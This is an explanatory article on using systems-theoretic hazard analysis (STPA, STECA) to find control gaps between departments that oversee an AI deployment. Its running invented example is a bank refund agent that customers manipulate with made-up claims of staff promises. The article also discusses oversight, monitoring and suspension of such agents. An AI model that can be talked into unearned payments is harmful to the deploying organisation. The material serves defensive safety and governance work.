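# Hazard Analysis of Control Gaps Between Organisational Units in AI Deployments

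## What a control gap is and how hazard analysis finds it

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering used to identify how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers developed it for missiles, aircraft and chemical plants, and most of its methods are designed to find parts that might break. But in organisations that deploy AI, several departments often share the oversight of one system, and harm can arise between them even when each does its own job correctly. Systems-theoretic hazard analysis, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT have developed since the early 2000s, suits this problem because analysts can use it to describe people, departments and software in the same terms.

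Take an invented case, the refund agent. A bank runs a customer-service AI agent, built on a model it bought from a supplier, that can read customers' accounts and issue refunds. Customers have discovered that if they describe a phone call in which a member of staff promised them their money back, the agent often pays, whether or not the call took place. Suppose it pays forty false refunds a day at £60 each, or £2,400 a day. (All figures for the refund agent are illustrative.)

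Three units at the bank could stop this. The model risk function, which validates and approves models, could suspend its approval. The product function, which builds and runs the service, could lower the refund limit or rewrite the agent's instructions. The security function, which protects the bank from attack, could cut off the agent's access to the payment system. None does, because each thinks the problem belongs to another. Model risk tested the model before launch and regards live fraud as an operating problem for product. Product sees people deceiving the agent, which looks like an attack, and expects security to deal with it. Security sees no stolen password or intruder. It sees an approved agent making poor decisions with access the bank gave it, and regards those decisions as a matter for model risk.

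The bank has a control gap, which is a defect at the boundary between units that leaves a safety requirement unenforced. Here, the requirement is that the agent must not pay refunds the bank does not owe. The control is missing because each unit has a sensible reason for leaving the matter alone, so the agent pays these refunds. Controls can also conflict, as when security blocks the refund tool and product restores it because the service appears broken. In other cases, a control comes too late or is lost when one unit hands a job to another.

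The refund agent is made up, but the same pattern appears in older, real cases. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes the loss of a Milstar satellite and its launch vehicle to a typing error in a file of flight data. Nobody had tested the software with the real file, because each developer thought someone else was doing so. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) retells a smaller case from the accident researcher Leplat. At an iron and steel plant, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it.

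### Safety as a property of the whole system

The 2004 paper that discusses the steel plant also introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a general account of how accidents come about. According to STAMP, accidents happen when a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken.

Safety, on this view, is an emergent property, meaning that it comes from the way parts interact and no part has it by itself. In Leveson's example, an engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens and shuts, but cannot determine whether it is safe without knowing what plant it sits in and what the other components do.

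An accident at a chemical reactor in England shows that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water that cooled the reaction. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. When it received a signal of low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. With the water held at a low rate, the reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had met its requirements, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

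The older methods of hazard analysis have trouble with accidents like this one. Failure modes and effects analysis goes through a system part by part, asking how each part might fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and traces back through a branching diagram of ANDs and ORs to the failures that could cause it. Both work well for the electromechanical machines that engineers designed them for. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, notes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and argues that their assumptions about causes are no longer complete.

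Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in their handbook that traditional methods treat failures as random events with probabilities, but software and people do not behave that way. Of the traditional methods' assumptions, this one matters most for the refund agent. Suppose that each of the bank's three units, working alone, would miss one fraud in ten. If their errors were independent, only one fraud in a thousand would get past all three, and the bank would look well protected. But the errors are not independent. Each unit stands back because the other two exist, so adding a fourth overseer might even make things worse.

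An analyst could add a box to a fault tree that reads "security does not cut off access", but a search for failures gives no particular reason to add it, because security has followed its own procedures. Thomas (2024) makes the broader point in a set of teaching slides, *STPA Introduction*, that models built on chains of failure include deviations from specified behaviour but omit behaviour that meets the specification and still causes harm. Whether the newer methods find more in practice is a separate, empirical question. Leveson and Thomas say that they have in every comparison, though the two are hardly neutral.

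### The control loop

STAMP takes its basic concepts from control engineering. A controller is a person, team or program that can act on a process to keep it within limits. It issues control actions, such as commands, approvals or restrictions, and receives feedback, which is information about the state of the process. Together these form a control loop. For example, a thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting, and turns the heating on or off.

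Leveson lists four conditions that any controller has to meet, which go back to the cybernetics of Ross Ashby in the 1950s:

- It must have a goal.
- It must be able to affect the process.
- It must be able to find out what state the process is in.
- It must have a model of the process.

STAMP calls the last of these the process model. A thermostat's process model is a temperature, a setting and perhaps a rule about how rooms warm up, while a person's or team's is a set of beliefs, which can be false.

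False process models explain a large share of the accidents in which nothing broke. Thomas explains the loss of the Mars Polar Lander this way. When the spacecraft lowered its legs during descent, the movement made the footpad sensors send a momentary signal. The software's process model changed from "descending" to "landed", and the software shut down the engines. The lander fell and hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour. Every part of the control loop did what its designers had specified, but the command to cut the engines was unsafe because the process model no longer matched the spacecraft's actual state.

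The product function at the bank is in a similar position. Its goal is to settle complaints quickly without paying out wrongly, and it can change the agent's limits and instructions at any time. Its feedback is a dashboard of complaints closed and customer satisfaction scores. A customer who has just tricked the agent into paying £60 closes the complaint and leaves an excellent score, so the fraud improves the figures on the dashboard. The product team has the authority and skill to act, but nothing in its process model indicates a problem.

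A unit's process model also covers the other units. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to examine a controller's beliefs about the other controllers in the system, "especially beliefs needed for coordination". All three units at the bank hold a false belief of this kind. Product thinks security is handling the fraud, security thinks model risk is, and model risk thinks product is. Better fraud figures on product's dashboard would not correct product's belief, because the figures describe the agent and product is mistaken about security.

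### Why a department counts as a controller

A department can meet the four conditions just as a machine can. It has goals, can approve or forbid things, gets reports, and forms a picture of what is going on. Leveson gives the example of an oil refinery manager, who needs a model of how well the safety equipment is maintained, how well trained the workers are, and how far they follow the safety rules. The oil company's chief executive needs a less detailed model of each refinery and a wider one of the whole business. Any of these models can go out of date, as the lander's did.

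Treating departments as controllers matters because their decisions, like the actions of components, can combine to cause an accident. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have shut the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, who normally stayed to check them, had gone up to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light, so he assumed that someone had closed them. Other people had decided on the design of the ship and the harbour, the cargo, the passenger numbers and the timetable. Leveson, drawing on an analysis by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, observes that these decision makers did not know how their choices affected one another's, though each "operated 'reliably'" on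 the information they had.

Leveson and Thomas also apply the method to an ordinary company. One of their diagrams shows how a firm might organise its engineering work, with four controllers at the same level. This structure relies on the four to coordinate their projects but makes nobody responsible for ensuring that they do. Only the company president is above all four, and the handbook remarks that the president is unlikely to suit the job of coordinating them. A reader can see this gap in the diagram before doing any analysis.

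Engineers use "control" to mean much more than managers giving orders. Leveson and Thomas include machine interlocks, maintenance routines, incentive schemes and workplace culture, and say explicitly that they do not mean making individuals comply through military-style authority. Control can also be loose, as when a manager sets an objective and leaves the team to decide how to meet it. Model risk controls the refund agent in this broad sense although nobody there operates it, because the bank will not run a model that model risk has refused to approve.

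Control also does not imply obedience. When an analyst draws an arrow from security to the agent's access rights, it shows only that security has some means of changing them. The analysis then examines whether the change happens, and whether it happens in time.

Drawing a department as a single box hides any disagreement inside it. Leveson and Thomas accept this on a first pass. They group the pilots of an aircraft as one "flight crew" and add detail later if needed. That seems a reasonable place to start for three units and one agent.

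### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure that uses STAMP, a theory about accidents, to look for hazards before an accident happens. The engineering standards body SAE released the first STPA standard for all industries in March 2025. According to the MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), practitioners from more than 47 companies spent five years writing it. STPA has four steps.

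The analyst begins by identifying which losses the analysis should prevent and which hazards lead to them. A loss is an outcome that the organisation or the people affected regard as unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under bad enough conditions. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference with a nuclear power plant, where the loss is people dying and the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Engineers can prevent the release, but they can't control the wind direction, which partly determines whether people die. For the refund agent, one loss is the bank losing money, and one hazard is that the agent pays refunds the bank does not owe. Reversing the hazard gives the safety requirement that nobody at the bank is enforcing, which is that the agent must pay only refunds the bank owes.

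The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, and the control actions and feedback that pass between them. Controllers with more authority are drawn higher on the page, so control actions run downwards and feedback runs upwards.

In the third step the analyst takes each control action in the diagram and asks when it would be unsafe. STPA recognises four ways in which an action can lead to a hazard, and all four could happen at the bank:

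| How the action is unsafe | Refund-agent example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Security does not withdraw the agent's access to the payment system while customers are talking the agent into false refunds. |
| The controller gives it in the wrong context | Product raises the agent's refund limit while the fraud is going on. |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | Model risk orders a lower refund limit three weeks after the false refunds begin. |
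| The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long | Product suspends refunds for a weekend, then lifts the suspension before anyone has rewritten the agent's instructions. |

At £2,400 a day, the three-week delay in the third row costs the bank £50,400. The last row applies only to actions that have a duration, such as a suspension.

Most of the work in this step is stating the context. Raising a refund limit is normal for a product team, and only the fraud makes it dangerous. The context must describe the actual conditions, not the unit's beliefs about them, because the analysis covers the reasons for a mistake later. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but this does not guarantee that an analyst will think of every context in which an action could go wrong. When several units act on one agent, the analyst must also look for unsafe combinations of their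 actions.

A handbook rule that bears directly on control gaps forbids analysts from dismissing an unsafe action on the grounds that another safeguard would catch it. STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the safeguard does not work. An analyst therefore cannot ignore what the product unit might do on the assumption that security would step in. The three units at the bank went wrong by reasoning in the way this rule forbids.

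In the fourth step, the analyst works out how each problem could come about. These accounts are called loss scenarios, and some of them explain an unsafe control action. For example, security might leave the agent's access in place because its alarms detect stolen passwords and unusual logins, but not a customer lying in a chat window. Writing that security "was unaware of the fraud" would not be enough. Leveson and Thomas insist that the analyst also ask why a belief was wrong, since nobody can fix it without knowing where it came from.

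In other loss scenarios, a safe action fails to take effect. Suppose security does notice the fraud and cuts off the agent's access to the payment system. Months earlier, product had set up a second account so that the service would survive an outage. The agent switches to that account and keeps paying, and security closes the incident because it doesn't know the account exists.

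## Setting the scope and mapping what each unit controls

The agent kept paying through that second account because the security unit did not know what the product unit had built. An analyst would find the account only if the analysis covered the work of both units. The scope limits what the analyst can find, so the analyst has to set it before looking for unsafe actions.

### Losses, boundary and hazards

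To identify losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, finding out what each of them values, and rewriting each value as a loss. For the refund agent this might give four losses (the list is illustrative, like everything else about the example):

- L-1: The bank loses money.
- L-2: Customers lose money, or go without money the bank owes them.
- L-3: Customers' private information reaches people who have no right to it.
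- L-4: Customers cannot get a complaint dealt with.

Without L-4, the analysis would favour switching the agent off at the slightest doubt, because an agent that is off never pays a false refund. Product would reasonably object that people with real complaints need the service. With L-4 included, a badly timed shutdown also counts as a danger. The stakeholders can still rank the losses by importance. Every later finding traces back to at least one loss, so the bank can also use this ranking to decide which findings to deal with first.

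A loss should not mention a component or a cause. "Product sets the refund limit too high" mentions both, and it would assign blame before the analysis had begun. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to write down any loss they decide to leave out, so that readers don't mistake its absence for an oversight.

The next step is to set the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing it around whatever the system's designers have some control over, which for a nuclear plant includes the reactor but not the wind. In a bank, the boundary depends on who commissions the analysis. If the product team does, the boundary includes the agent's instructions and refund limit but excludes model approval and access rights. Analysts could then recommend better instructions, but not that security act sooner. Someone with authority over all three units therefore needs to commission the analysis, which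 at the invented bank means the chief operating officer.

Senior management also belongs inside the boundary, because only senior managers can change what the three units are supposed to do. So does the company that supplies the model. The bank can't see inside the model or rewrite it, but it can choose which version to run, test new releases and negotiate the contract. Customers, fraudsters and regulators stay outside, but the analyst still has to consider them, because the conditions that turn a hazard into a loss might include a fraudster posting the phone-call trick online.

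A wider boundary also changes how the analyst words the hazards. "The agent pays refunds the bank does not owe" is good enough for a first pass, but Leveson and Thomas want hazards to describe the whole system, and the agent is one component. If the product team removed the agent's power to pay and had staff pay whatever the agent recommended, the false refunds would continue, but the hazard as worded would no longer apply. "The refund service" is a better subject if it means the agent and the staff, systems and accounts used to pay refunds.

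| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The refund service pays refunds the bank does not owe. | L-1 | It must pay only refunds the bank owes. |
| H-2: The refund service withholds refunds the bank does owe. | L-2, L-4 | It must pay the refunds the bank owes, on time. |
| H-3: The refund service discloses account details to someone with no right to them. | L-2, L-3 | It must disclose account details only to people with a right to them. |
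| H-4: Customers have no working way to claim a refund. | L-2, L-4 | Customers must always have a working way to claim. |

Each constraint in the last column is the inverse of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas also describe constraints for when prevention fails. For H-1, such a constraint would read, "If the refund service pays refunds the bank does not owe, the bank must detect this and stop further payments." It does not specify which unit must detect the payments, and the analyst should not add one, because writing "product must detect this" would choose a solution before anyone had checked whether product could see the fraud.

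A state that the agent must be in to do its job doesn't belong on the list of hazards, even if it could lead to a loss. "The agent can issue refunds" is left out for this reason, just as "the aircraft is in flight" would be left out of a list for an aircraft. "The agent behaves unsafely" is left out because it is circular. Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, and adding detail later.

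### The mandates of the three functions

Once the boundary is drawn, the analyst needs to know what each unit inside it is supposed to do. For model risk, banking regulation is the obvious place to look, but much of what people say about the American rules is out of date. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued their guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026.

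The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps validators' main tasks the same. They check that a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor it as conditions change. They normally do the first checks before anyone uses the model. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The same principles apply to a model that a bank buys, even if the bank doesn't receive the code or data behind it, and the bank should keep checking that the model is fit for its purpose.

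The guidance does not cover the refund agent, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". An agent that holds a conversation and then pays someone also does not fit easily within the guidance's definition of a model, which covers only methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. The footnote leaves each bank to work out controls for such systems from its own risk management practices. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, but supervisors can act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsound practices.

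The agencies said in April that they planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI. In November the OCC, acting alone, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that the law had called artificial intelligence. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, and the uses it covers include payments and customer service. It bases risk more on what an agent can do than on how advanced it is, so a simple agent that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts text for staff. By that standard, the refund agent's most important feature is its access to the payment system.

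Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework sets no requirements for banks but lists things they "may" do. A bank may write down which systems an agent can reach and when someone should suspend it, and its board and senior management may name accountable executives and an owner for each use. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. There is a case for this, because banks already have people who handle fraud, compliance and technology. But it also divides responsibility for an agent like this one among existing units and leaves the bank to coordinate them.

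The invented bank pays refunds in pounds, so its own supervisor would be the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, and covers models they buy as well as those they build. An April 2026 amendment only clarified existing policy, according to the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026).

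SS1/23 fits the refund agent better than the American guidance does, because it allows a model's output to be qualitative. But it still defines a model as a "quantitative method", so it is arguable whether the agent counts as one. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) reported from a roundtable on SS1/23 that firms were still debating whether agentic behaviour counted. It also noted that firms have incentives to classify or declassify a system to manage the work involved. An analyst should therefore check whether the bank has entered the agent in its model inventory. If it hasn't, the model risk unit may have no mandate over the agent.

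Under SS1/23, a model's owner is accountable for its development and use, and for keeping its performance within expectations. Its developers build and test it. Its users rely on its outputs to make business decisions. Validators give an objective opinion on whether it suits a particular use. They should have no part in developing it and no stake in its approval. Large firms often also have a designated model risk function, which may be separate from the validators. It usually maintains the rules and may have the authority to restrict a model's use.

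At the bank, the product function would be the refund agent's owner, which supports model risk's view that live fraud is product's responsibility. The role of user is harder to fill because the PRA assumes that a person receives the model's output and then makes a decision. The refund agent decides and pays the money itself, so the bank has lost a person who might have noticed an odd claim.

Security's mandate comes from other documents. In the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, cybersecurity includes managing identities and access, monitoring, and responding to incidents, and a bank may treat an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. Many organisations also use the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2024 version describes outcomes, such as limiting access to authorised users and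 containing incidents, and leaves organisations to decide which department achieves them. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework includes the outcome that the organisation has assigned responsibility for overriding or deactivating an AI system that does not perform as intended, but it also leaves the choice of unit open. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of a profile that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

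Banks commonly divide these duties using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. People in the first line provide products and services and manage the risks that come with them. Risk experts in the second line monitor and challenge the first. Internal auditors form the third line and give the board an independent view of both. Product is in the first line, and model risk is usually in the second. Security often spans the first and second lines because some of its staff run access systems day to day and others set policy.

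The three lines model helps explain why the model risk unit does not intervene in the fraud. If its staff started running the refund service, they would later have to review their own decisions. The bank could close the control gap by merging the units, but it would lose the independence that the separation protects. The bank needs a way for separate units to act together, and the institute's 2020 revision of the model emphasises cooperation between the lines.

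Surveys suggest that divided ownership of AI is common. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of nearly 120 firms, found that 84% of firms using AI had someone accountable for their overall approach, yet most reported three or more accountable people or bodies. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,491 people across many industries in July 2024, and they reported an average of two leaders in charge of AI governance. Both surveys rely on people's descriptions of their own organisations. The number of owners also doesn't show how often divided ownership causes harm, because several owners can work well if each knows which part is theirs.

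Discussions among banks give a closer view of the boundaries between units, though they reflect only the views of people who chose to attend. Oliver Wyman's roundtable found that teams needed clarity on whether the first line, model risk or specialist validators should test AI outputs. In October 2025, the PRA and 21 firms discussed how to apply SS1/23 to AI (PRA, 2025). At roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026), several participants thought that traditional model validation, which emphasises how inputs lead to outputs, could not continue unchanged as generative and agentic systems spread. If they are right, testing before launch will catch fewer problems, and more will depend on whoever monitors the live system.

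### Acting on a running system and reviewing it

A mandate to "oversee" the refund agent could mean having the power to stop it immediately or only reading a report about it later. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, try to separate these two meanings. They use "control" for operational measures that take effect before or while a system runs, such as a fixed limit or a person who can step in. They use "oversight" for governance and for review after the event. Testers who try to break a system before launch are doing oversight in this sense, because someone still has to use a control to fix any weakness they find.

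STAMP defines control more broadly than Manheim and Homewood do, so much of what they call oversight appears in a control structure as a control action or as feedback. The analyst can avoid choosing between the two vocabularies by marking whether each arrow in the diagram takes effect before the agent runs, while it runs, or afterwards. For example, model risk's approval comes before the run, security's withdrawal of access comes during it, and an audit of last quarter's refunds comes afterwards, so the audit can help only with future refunds.

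Where the analyst draws the system boundary can change whether a person counts as overseeing the system or as a control within it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the system from outside if the system is only the line, but is a control within it if the system includes both. They accept either description as long as the organisation is clear about how the supervision works and what it is for. Under the wide boundary used for the refund agent, a clerk who checks refunds before the money leaves is a control within the refund service.

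The same care is needed with people "in the loop" and "on the loop". According to Morrison Foerster, in the OCC's framework a human in the loop reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop monitors actively and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". If the refund agent pays within seconds, a product manager watching a screen has no practical ability to stop a payment that has just appeared, but might stop the next hundred. A clerk in the loop could stop every payment, but Manheim and Homewood warn that some organisations add such a person mainly as a formality, in a process that leaves no room for judgement. A clerk with ten seconds per refund would be in that position.

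They also point out that reviewers can find only the failures they can recognise. Another review can catch what an earlier reviewer missed through inattention, but not a problem that none of the reviewers understands. Suppose model risk samples the agent's conversations each month. A customer who invents a phone call types much the same words as a customer who remembers a real one. Adding more reviewers wouldn't help unless the bank also gave them the phone records.

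### Building the control structure

The analyst can now draw the control structure. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a very abstract diagram and refining it. For the refund agent, the first diagram could have a box for the bank's management above a box for the refund service. This diagram is accurate, but it can't show a gap between units because it doesn't show the individual units.

The analyst then splits the upper box into senior management, model risk, product and security, and adds the model supplier to one side. The analyst also splits the lower box into the agent, which decides whether to pay each claim, and the payment system, which carries out the decision. This makes the agent a controller too, with the payment system beneath it.

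The analyst works out each unit's responsibilities from the safety constraints, asking what the unit would have to do for each one to hold. For the refund service to pay only what the bank owes, model risk has to find out before launch how the agent handles claims without evidence. Product has to set sensible limits and watch what the agent pays. Security has to keep the agent's access as narrow as its job allows. If no unit is responsible for part of a constraint, the analyst leaves that part unassigned and marks it, because a guess would hide the gap.

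Control actions need to be specific enough that someone could tell whether they had happened, such as "withdraw the agent's access to the payment system" rather than "manage AI risk". The analyst describes feedback by its content and frequency, so "monthly report of complaints closed" is better than "monitoring". For process models, the analyst writes down what people in the unit believe, including beliefs the analyst knows to be false.

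The last entry for each unit is its usual response time, measured from when the information arrives to when the action takes effect on the agent. A model risk manager may need only a minute to sign an order, but the response time is three weeks if it takes that long for a committee to meet first and for product to schedule the change afterwards. The table shows finished entries with illustrative contents.

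| Controller | Responsibilities | Control actions | Feedback | Process model | Usual response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior management | Divide duties between units; settle disputes | Assign duties; order a shutdown | Quarterly risk report; incidents that units escalate | The three units have the agent covered | Two weeks, or hours in a declared emergency |
| Model risk | Test the agent before launch and after major changes | Approve; set conditions; suspend approval | Test results; monthly performance report | The agent behaves as it did in testing | Three weeks |
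| Product | Run the service; keep refunds correct | Change the refund limit or instructions; suspend or restore refunds | Complaints closed; satisfaction scores | Satisfied customers mean the agent is working | One day |
| Security | Keep attackers out; keep access narrow | Grant or withdraw access to the payment system | Alarms for stolen passwords and unusual logins | The agent has one account | One hour after an alarm |
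| Model supplier | Maintain the model | Release, change or retire versions | Usage data; fault reports from the bank | The bank tests each version before using it | Ten days |
| The agent | Decide each claim | Pay, refuse or pass to staff | Customer's messages; account record | A described phone call is evidence of a promise | Seconds |

The diagram also needs arrows between units at the same level, such as a message from security to product when security withdraws access. The analyst should draw only the messages that people really send. If the analyst adds arrows just because teams sit near each other and presumably talk, the diagram will make the bank look well coordinated even if it isn't.

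### When the evidence disagrees

Policies describe what each unit is supposed to do, and access permissions show what its staff are able to do. Tickets, which are logged requests for changes and reports of faults, show what people have done and how long it took. Interviews are the best way to find out what people believe. Each source is useful for a different part of the control structure, and at most organisations the sources will conflict.

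Suppose the bank's policy allows only the security team to restore the agent's access to the payment system. The permissions show that two product engineers can restore it too, because someone gave them that power during an outage and never took it back. The tickets show that they have restored access twice in the past year. In an interview, the head of security is certain that nobody outside the security team can do it.

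The analyst should draw the arrow from product to the agent's access, since the engineers can control that access and STPA assumes the worst case. The policy goes in a note as the bank's intention. The head of security's belief goes into security's process model as stated, before anyone corrects it, because security has been making decisions based on it. Averaging the accounts, or using the most senior person's version, would hide the disagreement between them, which is the week's most useful finding.

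Sometimes a policy gives a unit a power that its staff can't use directly. The bank's policy might let model risk suspend the agent, although nobody in model risk has access to a switch that would do it. The tickets show that model risk asked product to make the last suspension, and product did so four days later. The analyst therefore draws one arrow from model risk to product and another from product to the agent, because a single arrow from model risk to the agent would hide the fact that model risk needs product's cooperation to suspend it.

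Tickets cover only the events somebody noticed, so a year without a ticket about false refunds might mean that there was no fraud or that no one was looking. People also tend to remember their quickest responses, so if a manager estimates an hour and the tickets show two days, the analyst should use two days. Where the records can't settle a question, the bank can run a drill. Morrison Foerster list suspension among the arrangements that the OCC's framework encourages banks to test for more consequential systems. In a test copy of the refund service, security would withdraw the agent's access while the analyst watched the payments. If refunds kept going out, the drill would reveal the second account to the staff taking part.

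### Why a RACI chart is not a control structure

Many organisations will feel they have already done this work because they have a RACI chart, a table with tasks down the side and people or units across the top. Each cell shows whether that person or unit is responsible for doing the task, accountable for the result, consulted beforehand or informed afterwards. The bank's chart might have a row for "stop misuse of the refund agent", with the product team responsible, the head of product accountable, security consulted and model risk informed.

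The chart helps settle arguments about whose job something is, and a bank without one would probably gain from writing one. But it would look the same whether or not the agent had a second account. It has no place for the command that stops the agent, the information that would prompt someone to give it, or the time before it takes effect. "Informed" might mean an alert within a minute or a line in next month's report. A chart also lists tasks separately, so it can't show that security's way of doing one task undoes product's way of doing another.

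A stricter chart doesn't solve this. Many organisations insist on exactly one accountable person per row, which prevents some confusion, but this rule applies only to tasks someone thought to list. It also gives the accountable person no new powers or information.

The analyst can treat the chart as another policy document, which is good evidence of what the bank intended. The analyst can test it by visiting each accountable person and asking them to demonstrate the task. At the invented bank, the head of product can show the analyst how to lower the refund limit in under a minute. When the analyst asks how the bank would discover false refunds, the head of product opens the dashboard of satisfaction scores.

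## Checking for actions and feedback that no unit owns

The head of product can lower the refund limit in under a minute but has no way of knowing when to do it. An analyst could easily miss this in the third step of STPA, because nobody asks when an action would be unsafe if it hasn't been drawn. The analyst therefore needs to check that the control structure is complete before looking for unsafe actions.

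### Three checks on a written plan

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for finding missing or inconsistent control in a written description of a system. Cody Fleming described it in his 2015 MIT thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*. It suits the stage when engineers have only a concept of operations, a document describing who will control the system, what they may do and what information they will receive. A bank with a live AI agent is past that stage, but an analyst can apply STECA to the bank's policies and job descriptions because they contain much the same information.

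The analyst turns the document into a table with a row for each control action. Each row lists the controller, the action, the process it affects, and the feedback the controller uses to observe that process. The analyst then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether safety responsibilities are adequate, and whether the controllers can coordinate.

Checking the loops mostly means looking for blank entries in the rows. For example, the policy "The bank will withdraw the agent's access if it misbehaves" leaves two entries blank. "The bank" is not a unit, so nobody in particular has to withdraw the access, and the policy doesn't explain how anyone would learn of the misbehaviour.

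The analyst checks responsibilities by going through the safety constraints and asking who enforces each one. This can reveal actions that the policy's writers never thought of, which looking for blanks in the table would miss because those actions have no row.

To check coordination, the analyst looks for rows in which several controllers affect the same process, since they may leave the job to one another or take conflicting actions. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) notes that this often happens because the controllers' process models don't match.

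When two units are assigned to one constraint, an analyst should find out how they would work together before treating the second as a backup. Leveson and colleagues warn that backups can encourage people to take risks, and give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The people who decided to launch it in cold weather were confident partly because its booster rockets had backup seals, called O-rings. But when the main seal failed, it caused the backup to fail too.

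### The NASA study

The most detailed account of these checks on a real organisation comes from NASA. After the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, investigators concluded that one cause was that the safety programme was not independent of the shuttle programme's manager. They recommended an Independent Technical Authority, similar to one the US Navy uses for submarine safety, which would take safety decisions away from the programme manager. NASA gave this authority to its Chief Engineer, who delegated parts of it to people called warrant holders.

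Leveson was part of an MIT group that analysed the new arrangement as NASA was introducing it. The group started with a single hazard, which was poor engineering and management decisions leading to a loss. From this they derived four requirements:

- Safety must come first in technical decisions.
- Highly qualified experts must make the safety decisions, with wide participation from the workforce.
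- Safety analyses must be available from the earliest stages of a project and throughout its life.
- People must have ways to raise technical concerns and get them resolved.

They then broke these down into 18 more specific requirements. Some came from general principles of safety management and others from the reports on the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. Leveson doubts that any universal list would be specific enough to be useful, so a bank would have to write its own rather than borrow NASA's, and the quality of the check would depend on the quality of that list.

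The group next mapped each requirement to the people responsible for it, using NASA's plans for the new authority. One requirement was that NASA must establish, enforce and maintain up-to-date safety standards, which the group traced to five parties. The Chief Engineer developed and maintained the standards, and warrant holders approved new ones in their own fields. "Trusted agents" represented the warrant holders on committees, a standards programme coordinated the work, and the headquarters safety office wrote general standards for processes such as hazard analysis. The requirement therefore had several owners, but they would also need to agree on where each one's work ended.

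Other requirements had no clear owner. NASA needed a channel for complaints about the new authority, but every route for raising a technical concern went through the warrant holders, so an engineer worried about a warrant holder had no defined way to report the concern. NASA also needed engineers and managers to learn how to use hazard analyses in their decisions, but the plans did not identify anyone to make sure they did.

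Moving work between departments caused a wider problem. Safety offices at NASA's centres had handled much of the hazard analysis, and the plan moved it to the engineers. Leveson agreed that it belonged there, but the plan didn't make clear who would provide the resources, update the analyses as designs changed, or keep the logs of known hazards. The old owners were giving up these jobs before the new ones had clearly taken them on.

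The same mapping revealed overlaps. The headquarters safety office kept some technical standards, including those for spacecraft that carry people, while others moved to the new authority. Because the plan did not clearly divide the standards between them, the two could have produced conflicting standards, or each could have left a standard to the other.

The group did the gap analysis first, then used STPA to look for unsafe actions. They asked how each person might carry out their responsibilities badly. The Chief Engineer, for instance, might never create a necessary standard, create an inadequate one, let it weaken under outside pressure, or fail to update it as conditions changed. The final list had about 250 risks. NASA's own team had separately identified about 100, relying on interviews and meetings led by risk experts. According to Leveson, the longer list included all of those.

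The MIT group's 250 risks and the NASA team's 100 are not directly comparable. The MIT group included more organisations, such as Congress and the White House, and many of its risks were close variants of the same risk for people in different jobs. NASA's team had a narrower purpose, and Leveson acknowledges that it may have considered and discarded some of the extra risks. Writing at the time of the study in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) judged that most of the 250 "appeared to be important and not easily dismissed", though this was the group's opinion of its own list. They also found the list too long to assess in full, so they sorted the risks into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and those that NASA's ordinary processes could handle.

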